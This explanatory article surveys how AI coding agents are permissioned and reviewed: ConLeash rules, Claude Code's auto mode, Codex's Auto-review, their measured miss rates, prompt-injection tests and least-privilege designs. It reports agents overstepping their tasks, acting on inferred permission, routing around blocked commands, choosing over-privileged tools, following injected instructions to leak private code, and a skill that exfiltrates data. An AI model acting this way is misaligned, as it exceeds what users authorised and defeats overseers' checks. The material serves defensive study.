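*x* stands for each of the four parts, and ⊑ means "no broader than". All four parts must fit, so permission to read a folder doesn't cover deleting from it. If the call falls outside every boundary, or if the closest rules conflict, ConLeash asks the user. The user can choose how broadly the answer applies, from this one file up to a whole folder, and ConLeash stores the choice as a new rule.

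The user can also state prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to external addresses, and no later "allow" overrides them. To enforce these prohibitions, ConLeash tracks sensitive data as the agent handles it, so compressing a private file doesn't make it look harmless.

A language model classifies each call, and ordinary code makes the decision. In tests, the classification took 4.7 seconds per call and the decision about 8 milliseconds, so the delay would be noticeable without stored results. Even if the code is reliable, a wrong classification leads to a wrong decision.

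Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and found that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had previously authorised. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and "Always allow" for a whole tool caught none. This comparison favours ConLeash because Li and colleagues identified the 291 calls using ConLeash's definition of a boundary. As they acknowledge, auto mode has a different purpose. It looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and writing to a second project folder usually isn't dangerous.

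The ConLeash paper reports a study of 16 people, most of whom used AI agents daily. Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Earlier decisions covered 41.9% of tool calls, which went through without a prompt. In three further tasks, participants wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash enforced 45. The other three were too vague to translate, such as "don't touch my photos".

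People using ConLeash committed themselves far more readily than Yan's participants, who settled only 19% of their rules in advance. The figures for the two groups measure different things, but a plausible reason for the gap is that someone using ConLeash decides about a real file and a real recipient, and can choose how broadly the decision applies, whereas Yan's participants had to decide about everything that might ever count as spending money.

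The 41.9% measures interruptions avoided, and a participant who chose too wide a boundary would have avoided even more. ConLeash also asks whenever a call crosses a boundary, and most of the overreach that Yan's participants allowed got through at prompts.

### A safe and an unsafe way to widen a decision

Suppose the worker's assistant asks to read `records/approved/june.csv`, then `records/approved/july.csv`, and she agrees both times because the records are approved. That reason applies to every file in `records/approved/`, so she could let the assistant read the whole folder. It could then open the new file in August without asking. The tool would still only read files, and the data would still go only into the draft.

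She could also widen the rule to everything in `records/`, but that folder includes `records/salaries/`, where her reason for agreeing doesn't apply. The next search could then bring a colleague's pay into a report meant for another firm without a permission prompt.

Even the narrower rule relies on people keeping unapproved files out of the approved folder. If someone puts a draft there, the agent may read it.

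A rule letting the assistant email any file in `reports/` to Alice would be unsafe, even though it fixes both the source and the recipient. Each report needs the manager's approval, and ConLeash's four-part boundary doesn't record whether she has given it. The rule would therefore turn her approval of one report into permission to send all the later ones. ConLeash also can't express a time limit, such as "allow for today". This step should use an "ask" rule or a check in the harness that waits for the manager's approval.

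### Letting software do the widening

ConLeash lets the user choose how broad a rule is, but an assistant can make that choice instead. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test system to compare this approach with other ways of involving people. They implemented six permission assistants and ran each in three scenarios with three simulated users. Yan describes one of the six as turning a single decision into a broader rule, and the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

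No assistant did best in every setting. Brigham and colleagues found that user input can greatly strengthen privacy and security, and that help from an AI model can reduce the mental effort of deciding. They also found that a design must allow for people who tire of prompts. Simulated users make it easy to test many designs, including on users who tire, but they can't show whether a real person would notice that a proposed rule is too broad.

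Software can also predict a user's permission decisions instead of relying on rules she sets. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied what influences these decisions and trained an assistant to predict later ones. This saves the user the work of writing rules, but it gives her no stated limit to inspect or correct. Li and colleagues object that predictions are probabilistic, so they can't guarantee that a critical limit holds.

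As a middle course, Yan suggests that the software look for a pattern in the user's answers and propose a narrow rule for her to confirm. After she approves several emails to one person, it might offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. The pattern would also include approvals she gave because she was tired, so she would have to read the proposed rule more carefully than she read the prompts.

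## Automated review in place of a person's approval

Rules written in advance leave many actions undecided, and people tend to approve these when prompted. Automated review gives the remaining decisions to a second model, which judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Deleting a folder, for example, may be what the user asked for or a disastrous mistake. An ordinary rule can't distinguish these cases because it matches only the command. A model can compare the command with the user's request, even if nobody foresaw that combination, but it can also misread what the user meant.

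### Consent to a procedure

A user who switches on automated review agrees to let a model decide which actions to allow. She doesn't consent to each action, because she never hears about most of them. Zhou and Zhang allow a designated reviewer to give approval, so the model's approval can count, but it isn't evidence that the user wanted that particular action.

This kind of delegation is reasonable if a user knows which actions the automated reviewer will decide on, roughly how often it errs and how to take back control of those decisions. Her delegation is harder to call consent if she never chose the mode. Claude Code now starts most sessions in auto mode, and a user who has set no preference gets a single notice at the top of her first terminal session.

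The worker can delegate only her own authority. If she turns on automated review, the reviewer may answer approval requests in her place, but it can't give the approval the report needs from her manager.

### Auto mode, step by step

Auto mode first checks an action against written rules. According to Anthropic, a "never" rule blocks the action in every mode, an "ask" rule still brings up a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule usually lets the action run. Of the remaining actions, edits in the working folder and most reads skip the classifier, which reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

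The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. The harness removes the agent's own prose and the results its tools returned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains that the agent might produce a persuasive excuse for a bad action, and that a web page or file might contain injected instructions. Without this material, the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up.

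The design in that post reviews actions in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and favours blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first has flagged. A separate check scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deploying to production, destroying files that existed before the session and merging code that no human has approved. The user can lift many of these blocks in the conversation, but only with specific approval. For example, saying "You can force-push" does not let the agent overwrite a shared code history unless the user also names the branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user says it should continue to apply.

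Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Other actions never reach the classifier. For example, if an organisation has set a connector's tool to "ask", the user gets the prompt directly in sessions where that setting applies.

The classifier also treats a condition stated in the conversation as a reason to block. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the block lasts until she lifts it, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met. So the worker would have to write that her manager has approved the report. If the agent looked up the approval itself, the harness would remove the result before the classifier could read it. A company can, however, write a small program that passes such a record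 to the classifier.

This is better than relying on the agent's restraint, but the condition is still only text, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that stated it. Yue believed this had happened to her instruction about the inbox.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user about the blocked action. If she approves it, auto mode resumes. When no user is present, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. In March, Claude Code ended the whole process instead.

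### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in late April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits where it can write files and whether it can use the network. It needs no review for actions inside the sandbox, but it must request approval for actions outside it. Auto-review sends those requests to a second Codex agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

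*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found another way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

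| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review, as of late May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to review | Actions that no rule or built-in exemption settles | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and tool calls that need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, most tool calls, project instructions | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
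| Repeated refusals | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets a prompt | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends |
| Overriding a refusal | The user names the action in the conversation or approves it from a list | The user approves one exact retry, which the reviewer can refuse again |

Codex's reviewer can look at a tool's results and run read-only checks, so it can find out where a job number came from. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written. When Anthropic tried giving its classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on examples of overreach.

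### From an option to the default

Auto mode became available on Team plans in March 2026, but an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default on individual paid plans and Team plans. The change took effect on 14 August, as Hall reported that day in *PSA* (2026). Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in.

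That exception no longer applies. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan and provider for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code and for sessions in its extension for the VS Code editor. Users who have set another default keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Sessions start in Manual mode for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for health data, as do automated runs with no user present. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

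### How often the reviewers err

A reviewer can let a dangerous action through (a miss) or block a harmless one (a false alarm), and a stricter reviewer usually misses less but raises more false alarms. Anthropic's engineering post reports that the classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its task. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of those real cases, but it would have raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary calls.

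With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that employees had already approved. The second figure measures how often the reviewer agreed with employees, not whether the requests were safe, because people sometimes approve dangerous commands.

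Anthropic's case for the new default rested partly on the study in which 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic also compared real auto-mode and manually approved sessions from May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones.

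These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how risky an ordinary session is in either mode. Suppose 1,000 people work in each mode and the safety systems flag 20 manual sessions and 60 automatic ones. At the published rates, each group would have between one and two harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

The users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review production changes themselves, and Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who does so. Manual sessions may therefore include more of the work in which serious damage is possible. This difference in work is less likely to explain the whole gap, because the gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested, but only random assignment could rule it out.

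### Tests by outside firms

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code repository and the surrounding environment. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

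The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier, so the unseen set is the better test. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of this set, the new one would have missed about 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks or say whether false alarms rose, and it cautions that 7% is not an estimate for real traffic.

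A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested how well the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July resisted prompt injection. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times.

| Product and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 0.09% (average across models) |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

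The lack of successful attacks with Anthropic's reviewer is weak evidence that it helps, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The best evidence in this test that a reviewer helps comes from Codex, where attacks succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as without it. Ten runs of one scenario also aren't ten separate attacks. If each of the 72 scenarios counts only once, finding no successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

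The comparison between the companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser connection and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version might score differently. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, which, if anything, should have made the test harder for Claude.

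Anthropic chose the testers, and both firms' results come from its own announcement. Willison (2026) would like to believe the injection results but wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic was open about the 17%, and the tests used attacks it hadn't seen. Both count in its favour, but neither shows how the reviewer performs on tasks that someone else picks.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

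*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a test, AmPermBench, in April. It contains 128 requests to clean up code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The intention is always clear, but the request may be vague about which items it covers, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each task has a fixed list of items the agent may touch, which sit among similar items it must leave alone.

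Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the list. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

The classifier did not review 93 of the changes because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder. Auto mode allows such edits without review on the grounds that a programmer can inspect and undo them later. In AmPermBench, however, some of those files controlled jobs and storage, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the file instead. A file in the project folder would seldom control a real storage service, so the count of 93 depends partly on how Ji and colleagues built the simulation.

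Of the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the safe ones. It therefore blocked about 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones, so its verdicts on these requests did not distinguish between the two. Some of the false alarms came from the agent retrying a command that auto mode had blocked, which inflates the false-alarm rate.

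Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% do not estimate the same rate, because they built AmPermBench from hard cases, while Anthropic's figure came from ordinary work. They tested one model and used another to judge each action. The judge agreed with a human checker in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Anthropic's current rules explicitly cover some of the tested situations, such as a command that affects other users' jobs on a shared cluster. The April results therefore show where this kind of reviewer is weak, but they don't give the current version's error rate.

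### Permission the user never gave

Anthropic's own account of the classifier's misses points to the same weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the shared code history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but as of March had found no rewording that did more good than harm.

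Requiring a user to name the exact action and target is sensible, and stricter than many people would be with a colleague. But the requirement is itself an instruction to a model, which may apply it badly. Michael and Roesner found that Claude created a draft on permission it claimed to have inferred from the prompt, so users can run into this problem outside programming too.

The reviewer can also correctly judge that the user asked for a command but miss the harm it would do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed the command the user had requested. One command also overwrote source code, and the other deleted three database tables. The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the reviewer a short report of what changed. With that report, the reviewer blocked both commands and the agent found a safe way to finish. The median review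 took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox run added half a second or more.

Auto mode gives heavy weight to the user's own words. *Ajar* (2026) reports that when an instruction was placed in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. A reviewer that defers to the user this much can restrain an agent that oversteps, but it offers little protection against a request the user hasn't thought through.

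### Whether the user can inspect the rule

Someone who writes the rule "never delete email" can read it and predict its effect. Users can also read the rules given to the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex. A command in Claude Code prints the classifier's default lists, and OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy with Codex's source code. Users of either product can add to the policy or adjust it.

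They can't tell from that text how the model will apply it to a new case. Whether an action is "irreversible" or involves "sensitive data" depends on a judgement that no one has written down. In most sessions, Claude Code explains a block only by naming the category the action fell into. The judgement can also change when the model is replaced, even if the text stays the same. Anthropic moved its classifier from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 between March and November. After an update like this, users may have to relearn what the reviewer tends to allow.

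### When agent and reviewer make the same mistake

A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. If *D* means that the agent proposes a dangerous action and *M* that the reviewer misses it, the chance of harm is

$$P(D \text{ and } M) = P(D)\times P(M \mid D)$$

The second factor is how often the reviewer misses the mistakes this agent makes. A reviewer that misses 10% of a company's test cases will stop nine in ten of the agent's errors only if those errors resemble the tests. When the reviewer and the agent come from the same developer, they may misread a vague request in the same way, and the reviewer would then miss more than 10% of the agent's errors.

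Anthropic's classifier is a Claude model that reviews other Claude models. If the usual classifier model is unavailable, Claude Code may use the same model that is running the session. The agent's prose is hidden from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for its actions, but both models may still misunderstand the request in the same way.

No published figure isolates the effect of errors shared by the agent and the classifier. Anthropic's 17% figure comes from cases where Claude really overreached, so it includes any shared errors. The 5.7% figure comes from synthetic cases and mostly excludes them. Shared errors would produce a gap in this direction, but the two sets also contain different kinds of action, which could explain it too.

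Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review doesn't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its aims, since such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

Human reviewers don't share a model's training, but they get tired, and they often approve overreach even when rested. A system can also combine human and automated review by having the model pass doubtful actions to a person, as one version did in Yan's comparison with 113 people.

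### What ordinary code adds

Tests of an automated reviewer show what share of dangerous actions it stopped in a particular sample. Those results are weaker evidence when the agent's work changes, and an attacker will look for the cases where the reviewer fails. By contrast, if ordinary code blocks every call to the email tool, no email leaves by that tool, however the request is worded, as long as the code is correct and every call passes through it.

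The difference between an automated reviewer and a prohibition in code grows when an agent tries again. At a 17% miss rate, there is about a 43% chance that at least one of three independent attempts would get past the reviewer. Both products include an instruction not to work around a refusal, but a prohibition in code would block repeated attempts as well as the first.

Anthropic builds this distinction into its settings. An organisation can add its own prohibitions to the classifier's instructions, but an exception written by one of its developers may override them. If the organisation instead puts a "never" rule in its managed settings, the rule applies before the classifier runs, and nobody below that level can remove it.

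Rules enforced in code can cover too little. Claude Code's command rules match text, so a rule against one command for publishing code may not match another command with the same effect. A model reviewing the second command may recognise that it does the same thing. This is a good reason to use both, with coded rules for the few actions that must never happen and a model reviewer for the many that nobody listed.

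Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed use roughly this division, though Anthropic selected them for a promotional article. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro prohibit the most dangerous commands outright and leave the rest to auto mode. A manager at Garner Health uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

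## Least privilege in what an agent is granted

Rules and automated reviewers limit how an agent may use authority it already holds. An organisation can also give the agent less authority to begin with. If the assistant's mail credential only lets it read messages, the assistant can't send the report to the wrong firm, even if a reviewer makes a mistake.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", a principle computer scientists call least privilege. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this definition to agents. The principle is useful because nobody has to predict what will go wrong. An agent that loses an instruction or follows an injected command can still do only what its permissions allow.

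Ordinary software seldom meets this standard. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. It also cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting service.

### Where to narrow a grant

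The people who set up an agent can narrow its authority at five levels.

| Level | What they narrow | In the report example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The tools the model can call | Record search, a text editor and email, but no payments |
| Each call | Whether an operation may run now | The email waits for the manager's approval |
| Arguments | The values a call may contain | The folder is `records/approved/` and the recipient is Alice |
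| Data returned | What the agent receives from an allowed call | Sales figures without the clients' names |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | The reviewing agent gets the draft but no mailbox |

Hiding tools is the simplest of these. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving an agent an approved list of tools and using separate roles for reading and writing. But a single visible tool can still have too much access. A search tool might work in the salaries folder as well as the approved one, so the arguments passed to a tool need limits too. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, ToolFence, that also checks where a sensitive argument came from. It could accept Alice's address from the company directory and reject one from a retrieved record.

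Limiting the data a tool returns protects against a different mistake. If the search tool removes clients' names before the model receives the records, the agent can't put a name in the report by accident.

When an agent delegates work, it should pass on no more authority than it has, and usually less. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats this narrowing at each delegation as the mark of a well-formed system. Some credentials enforce it with cryptography, so that a sub-agent can add restrictions to its token but can't remove any. These credentials don't stop two sub-agents from jointly exceeding a shared limit.

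Someone who reviews each tool separately can also miss what the tools do together. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but the agent can combine data from all four and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Parkinson and colleagues single out one dangerous combination, in which an agent has private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out.

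### How long a permission lasts

A permission can also last too long, and temporary access without an expiry date tends to become permanent. With just-in-time access, an agent receives a permission when a task needs it and loses it when the task is done. Microsoft suggests keeping an agent's identity permanent, so that people can trace its actions, but letting its stronger roles expire.

Suppose the worker sends one report every 90 days and the mail credential lasts 15 minutes each time. An attacker who steals the credential at a random moment would have about a 0.01% chance of finding it valid. The short lifetime protects much less against an instruction hidden in the records, because the agent reads them during the task, when it may already hold the credential. A better protection against that attack is to issue the credential only after the agent has finished reading and the manager has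 approved the text.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, an official guide to running agents on Amazon's cloud, combines several of these limits. The agent has a standing role that covers its general job. A separate "permission boundary" caps what that role can do, even if someone later edits the role's permissions. For each task, the agent gets a temporary credential that lasts 15 to 60 minutes, with a policy that limits it to what the task requires. Further conditions can restrict the credential to certain regions, networks or hours, so a thief could do less with it.

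If one operation needs more authority, AWS recommends a workflow that grants the extra permission and withdraws it automatically afterwards. AWS also recommends checking for unused permissions every quarter.

### Asking an outside service for more

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), published on 28 July, contains its current rules on permissions. These rules apply to connections over the web, and support for them is optional. The client is the part of the harness that connects to the service, and the server is the program that offers the service's tools.

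The client first contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and can name the scopes that the client should request. If it names none, according to a June 2026 draft on the Model Context Protocol's website, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which should contain only the minimum for basic use. Least privilege at this step therefore depends on whoever wrote the list, because a client that follows the rules will request every scope the server supports if the list includes them all.

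Later the agent may call a tool that its token doesn't cover. The server again rejects the call and lists the missing scopes, and the client requests a wider token, a process called step-up authorisation. This suits the worker's report because she could connect the records on Monday and see the request for email access only when the report is ready to send.

When the client needs more access, it requests the new scopes together with those it already has. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that oversees the protocol, says long tasks may need further privileges as new information emerges. But each such request expands the token's permissions, which stay expanded until the token expires or the client requests less access.

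Step-up also doesn't restrict authority that the agent received too early. In an example from WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, an agent calls a tool to delete a production database. The server allows the call because the user granted an administrator scope three hours earlier. The protocol's step-up procedure gives the server no way to confirm that a person still agrees.

### Credentials broader than the task

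Parkinson and colleagues use a coding assistant connected to GitHub to show how far an agent's permissions can exceed what a task needs. If the user logs in with an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository needs two tools, both read-only.

In a reported attack on this kind of setup, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A newer type of GitHub token can restrict access to reading a single repository, which would have stopped the attack.

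Excess authority can also do damage without an attacker. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email in February 2026 only had to suggest what to archive or delete, so a read-only credential would have been enough.

### Excess in agent skills

Wu and colleagues measured how often excess comes from add-ons called skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. One skill they found, "deep-work", tracks a user's working sessions on her own computer. When she asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also leads the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect her network settings and command history.

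SkillScope is a tool that checks skills for over-privileged actions, meaning actions that the user's request doesn't authorise or that the task can be completed without. It first maps a skill's instructions and code into a graph of possible actions and picks out those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates requests a user might make, runs the skill with and without each suspicious action, and has a language model judge whether the action was authorised and necessary.

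SkillScope confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces (9.6%) were over-privileged. In 5,541 of them, the excess came at least partly from the written instructions, so a scan of the code alone would miss much of it. About 45% of the over-privileged skills collected or sent too much data, and 55% ran commands or other operations that the task didn't need.

When Wu and colleagues checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand, about 94% of the findings held up after weighting. A hand-labelled test suggests a higher share of errors. In that test, the tool wrongly flagged six of 100 clean skills. Because most skills are clean, the same rate across the full collection would produce about 3,700 false flags, more than half of all the skills it flagged. The check of flagged skills is better evidence for the total because it examined them directly. The clean skills in the labelled test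 were probably harder to judge than most.

The 9.6% is a share of published skills, and some skills have far more users than others, so it doesn't measure how often people encounter the problem. It also counts skills whose needless actions might never hurt anyone. A user who installs a skill still can't assume it will do only what she asks.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to know

Wu and colleagues' definition depends on the request because the same action can be right for one task and excessive for another. Someone who asks a skill to analyse her code and share the result wants it to send a report, while someone who asks for a private summary doesn't. No fixed set of permissions fits both requests, and a set large enough for everything an agent might do is too large for almost any single task.

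AWS suggests working out permissions from past use, with software that reads access logs and proposes a narrower policy. This works well for an agent that does the same job every night, but less well for the worker's assistant, which might handle a report on Monday and a travel booking on Tuesday. Past use can also include access that the agent never needed.

Even within a single task, the approved records might refer to a price list in another folder, or an error might show that the figures are out of date. So the person who grants permission has to estimate what access the agent will need, based on how she expects it to do the work.

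### Choosing a plan that needs less

An agent can often do the same work in several ways, which need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan. They express the condition as

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g)\quad\text{such that}\quad A(\pi)\subseteq G$$

Here *g* is the goal, and *Π_q(g)* is the set of plans that achieve it with at least quality *q*. *A(π)* is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires, and *G* is the set that the agent currently has. The agent should look for a plan that is good enough and requires only permissions it already has.

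Suppose two plans would produce an equally accurate and complete report. One analyses the approved records on the worker's own system, while the other retrieves a wider dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service.

| Permission | In the worker's grant | Local plan | Outside service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Read the wider dataset | No | Not needed | Needed |
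| Send data to the analysis service | No | Not needed | Needed |
| Email the approved report to Alice | Yes | Needed | Needed |

Only the local plan meets the condition. A system that started with the outside-service plan and removed every unused permission would still ask for all four, because that plan uses them all. If the worker saw only this request, she might think that the report itself required sending data to another company.

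If no plan fits, Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent ask for a specific extension, agree on a more modest result, or ask the user what she wants. When neither of two plans is clearly better, for example because one reads more sensitive records and the other sends less sensitive ones outside, the agent can present both and let her decide.

A broad grant weakens this condition. If the worker had already connected the whole records store and the analysis service, both plans would meet it. The agent would then need another reason to prefer the local plan, and Zhou and Zhang recommend comparing how much each plan reads and discloses, its cost, and the effort it requires from the user. The agent also has to know what each tool does. A search tool that sends its queries to an outside company without the agent's knowledge would make the local plan look safer than it is.

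### Exploring first and acting later

An agent often needs less access to choose between plans than to carry one out, so authorisation can be given in stages. The worker's agent might first list the approved files and read their column headings without opening the records. If the headings show that the files contain the figures it needs, it can propose the local plan. If not, it asks for access to one more folder and says how it would use that folder.

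Zhou and Zhang recommend that this second request explain the extra access and mention any less intrusive alternative. They also propose letting one answer from the user cover several related tool calls, as long as they all stay within what the user decided.

Exploration is itself risky, because a file name can reveal a secret and a heading can contain an injected instruction. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to send anything outside during the first stage, since it doesn't need to until it has a plan.

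### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a more automatic version, which they have not yet tested as a whole. An agent normally has a small *baseline* of authority. It can get more within an *envelope* that its owner sets in advance, but each extra grant expires. A *ceiling* always forbids certain combinations, such as having private data, untrusted text and an outside channel in the same session.

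Borrowed authority costs units from a budget that refills over time. The agent can compare prices before it picks a tool and can return a permission early to stop paying for it. A separate issuer, which controls the credentials, charges

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1-\phi}\sum_{g} h_g\, w_g$$

units per minute. For each borrowed permission *g*, *w_g* is its power, which Parkinson and colleagues set at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h_g* starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The fraction *φ* measures how much of a forbidden combination the session already contains.

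In one example, an agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository. It has read public issues, which anyone can write, so it already has one of the three forbidden ingredients. With *φ* at 1/3, reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, which raises *φ* to 2/3, and reading and writing together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, then writes for six and returns both permissions uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

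In another simulation, the agent receives an injected instruction to copy the user's private code and publish it. It borrows read access to eight private repositories, one after another, and the price rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. Its attempts to publish fail at the ceiling. They still fail after the loans end, because the private code remains in the model's context and the issuer still counts it.

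The ceiling provides most of the protection, because a budget limits only how long an agent holds authority, and an agent can leak a file in seconds. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop the agent's legitimate work. The guarantees hold only if every credential passes through the issuer and somebody has labelled the data correctly, which would be hard to ensure in a company with many connected services.

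The ceiling could also block the worker's report. The approved records are private and the email goes outside the company, so one note from a supplier among the records would complete the forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues allow the owner to approve an exception for one use. The manager's approval could provide that exception if the issuer could verify it.

### Whether agents choose the smaller tool

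The budget scheme assumes that an agent will economise when it can compare prices. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose less powerful tools without prices to compare. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, from health care to computer infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools have limited authority and three have more.

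In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the ordinary personnel system, which checks the change and notifies the people affected. It can also write directly to the database or use master credentials to change every company directory.

Calls to the limited tools can fail with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The agent has five turns and can retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three limited ones.

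Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%, followed by Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. The rate was 31.8% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 21.0% for Kimi K2.5, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Tool failures made even a careful model, GPT-5.2, much more likely to choose a powerful tool. It did so immediately in five scenarios, in 13 after one limited tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Models most often used tools that gave them administrator rights or skipped a safety check, and least often tools that affected more people or systems than the task required.

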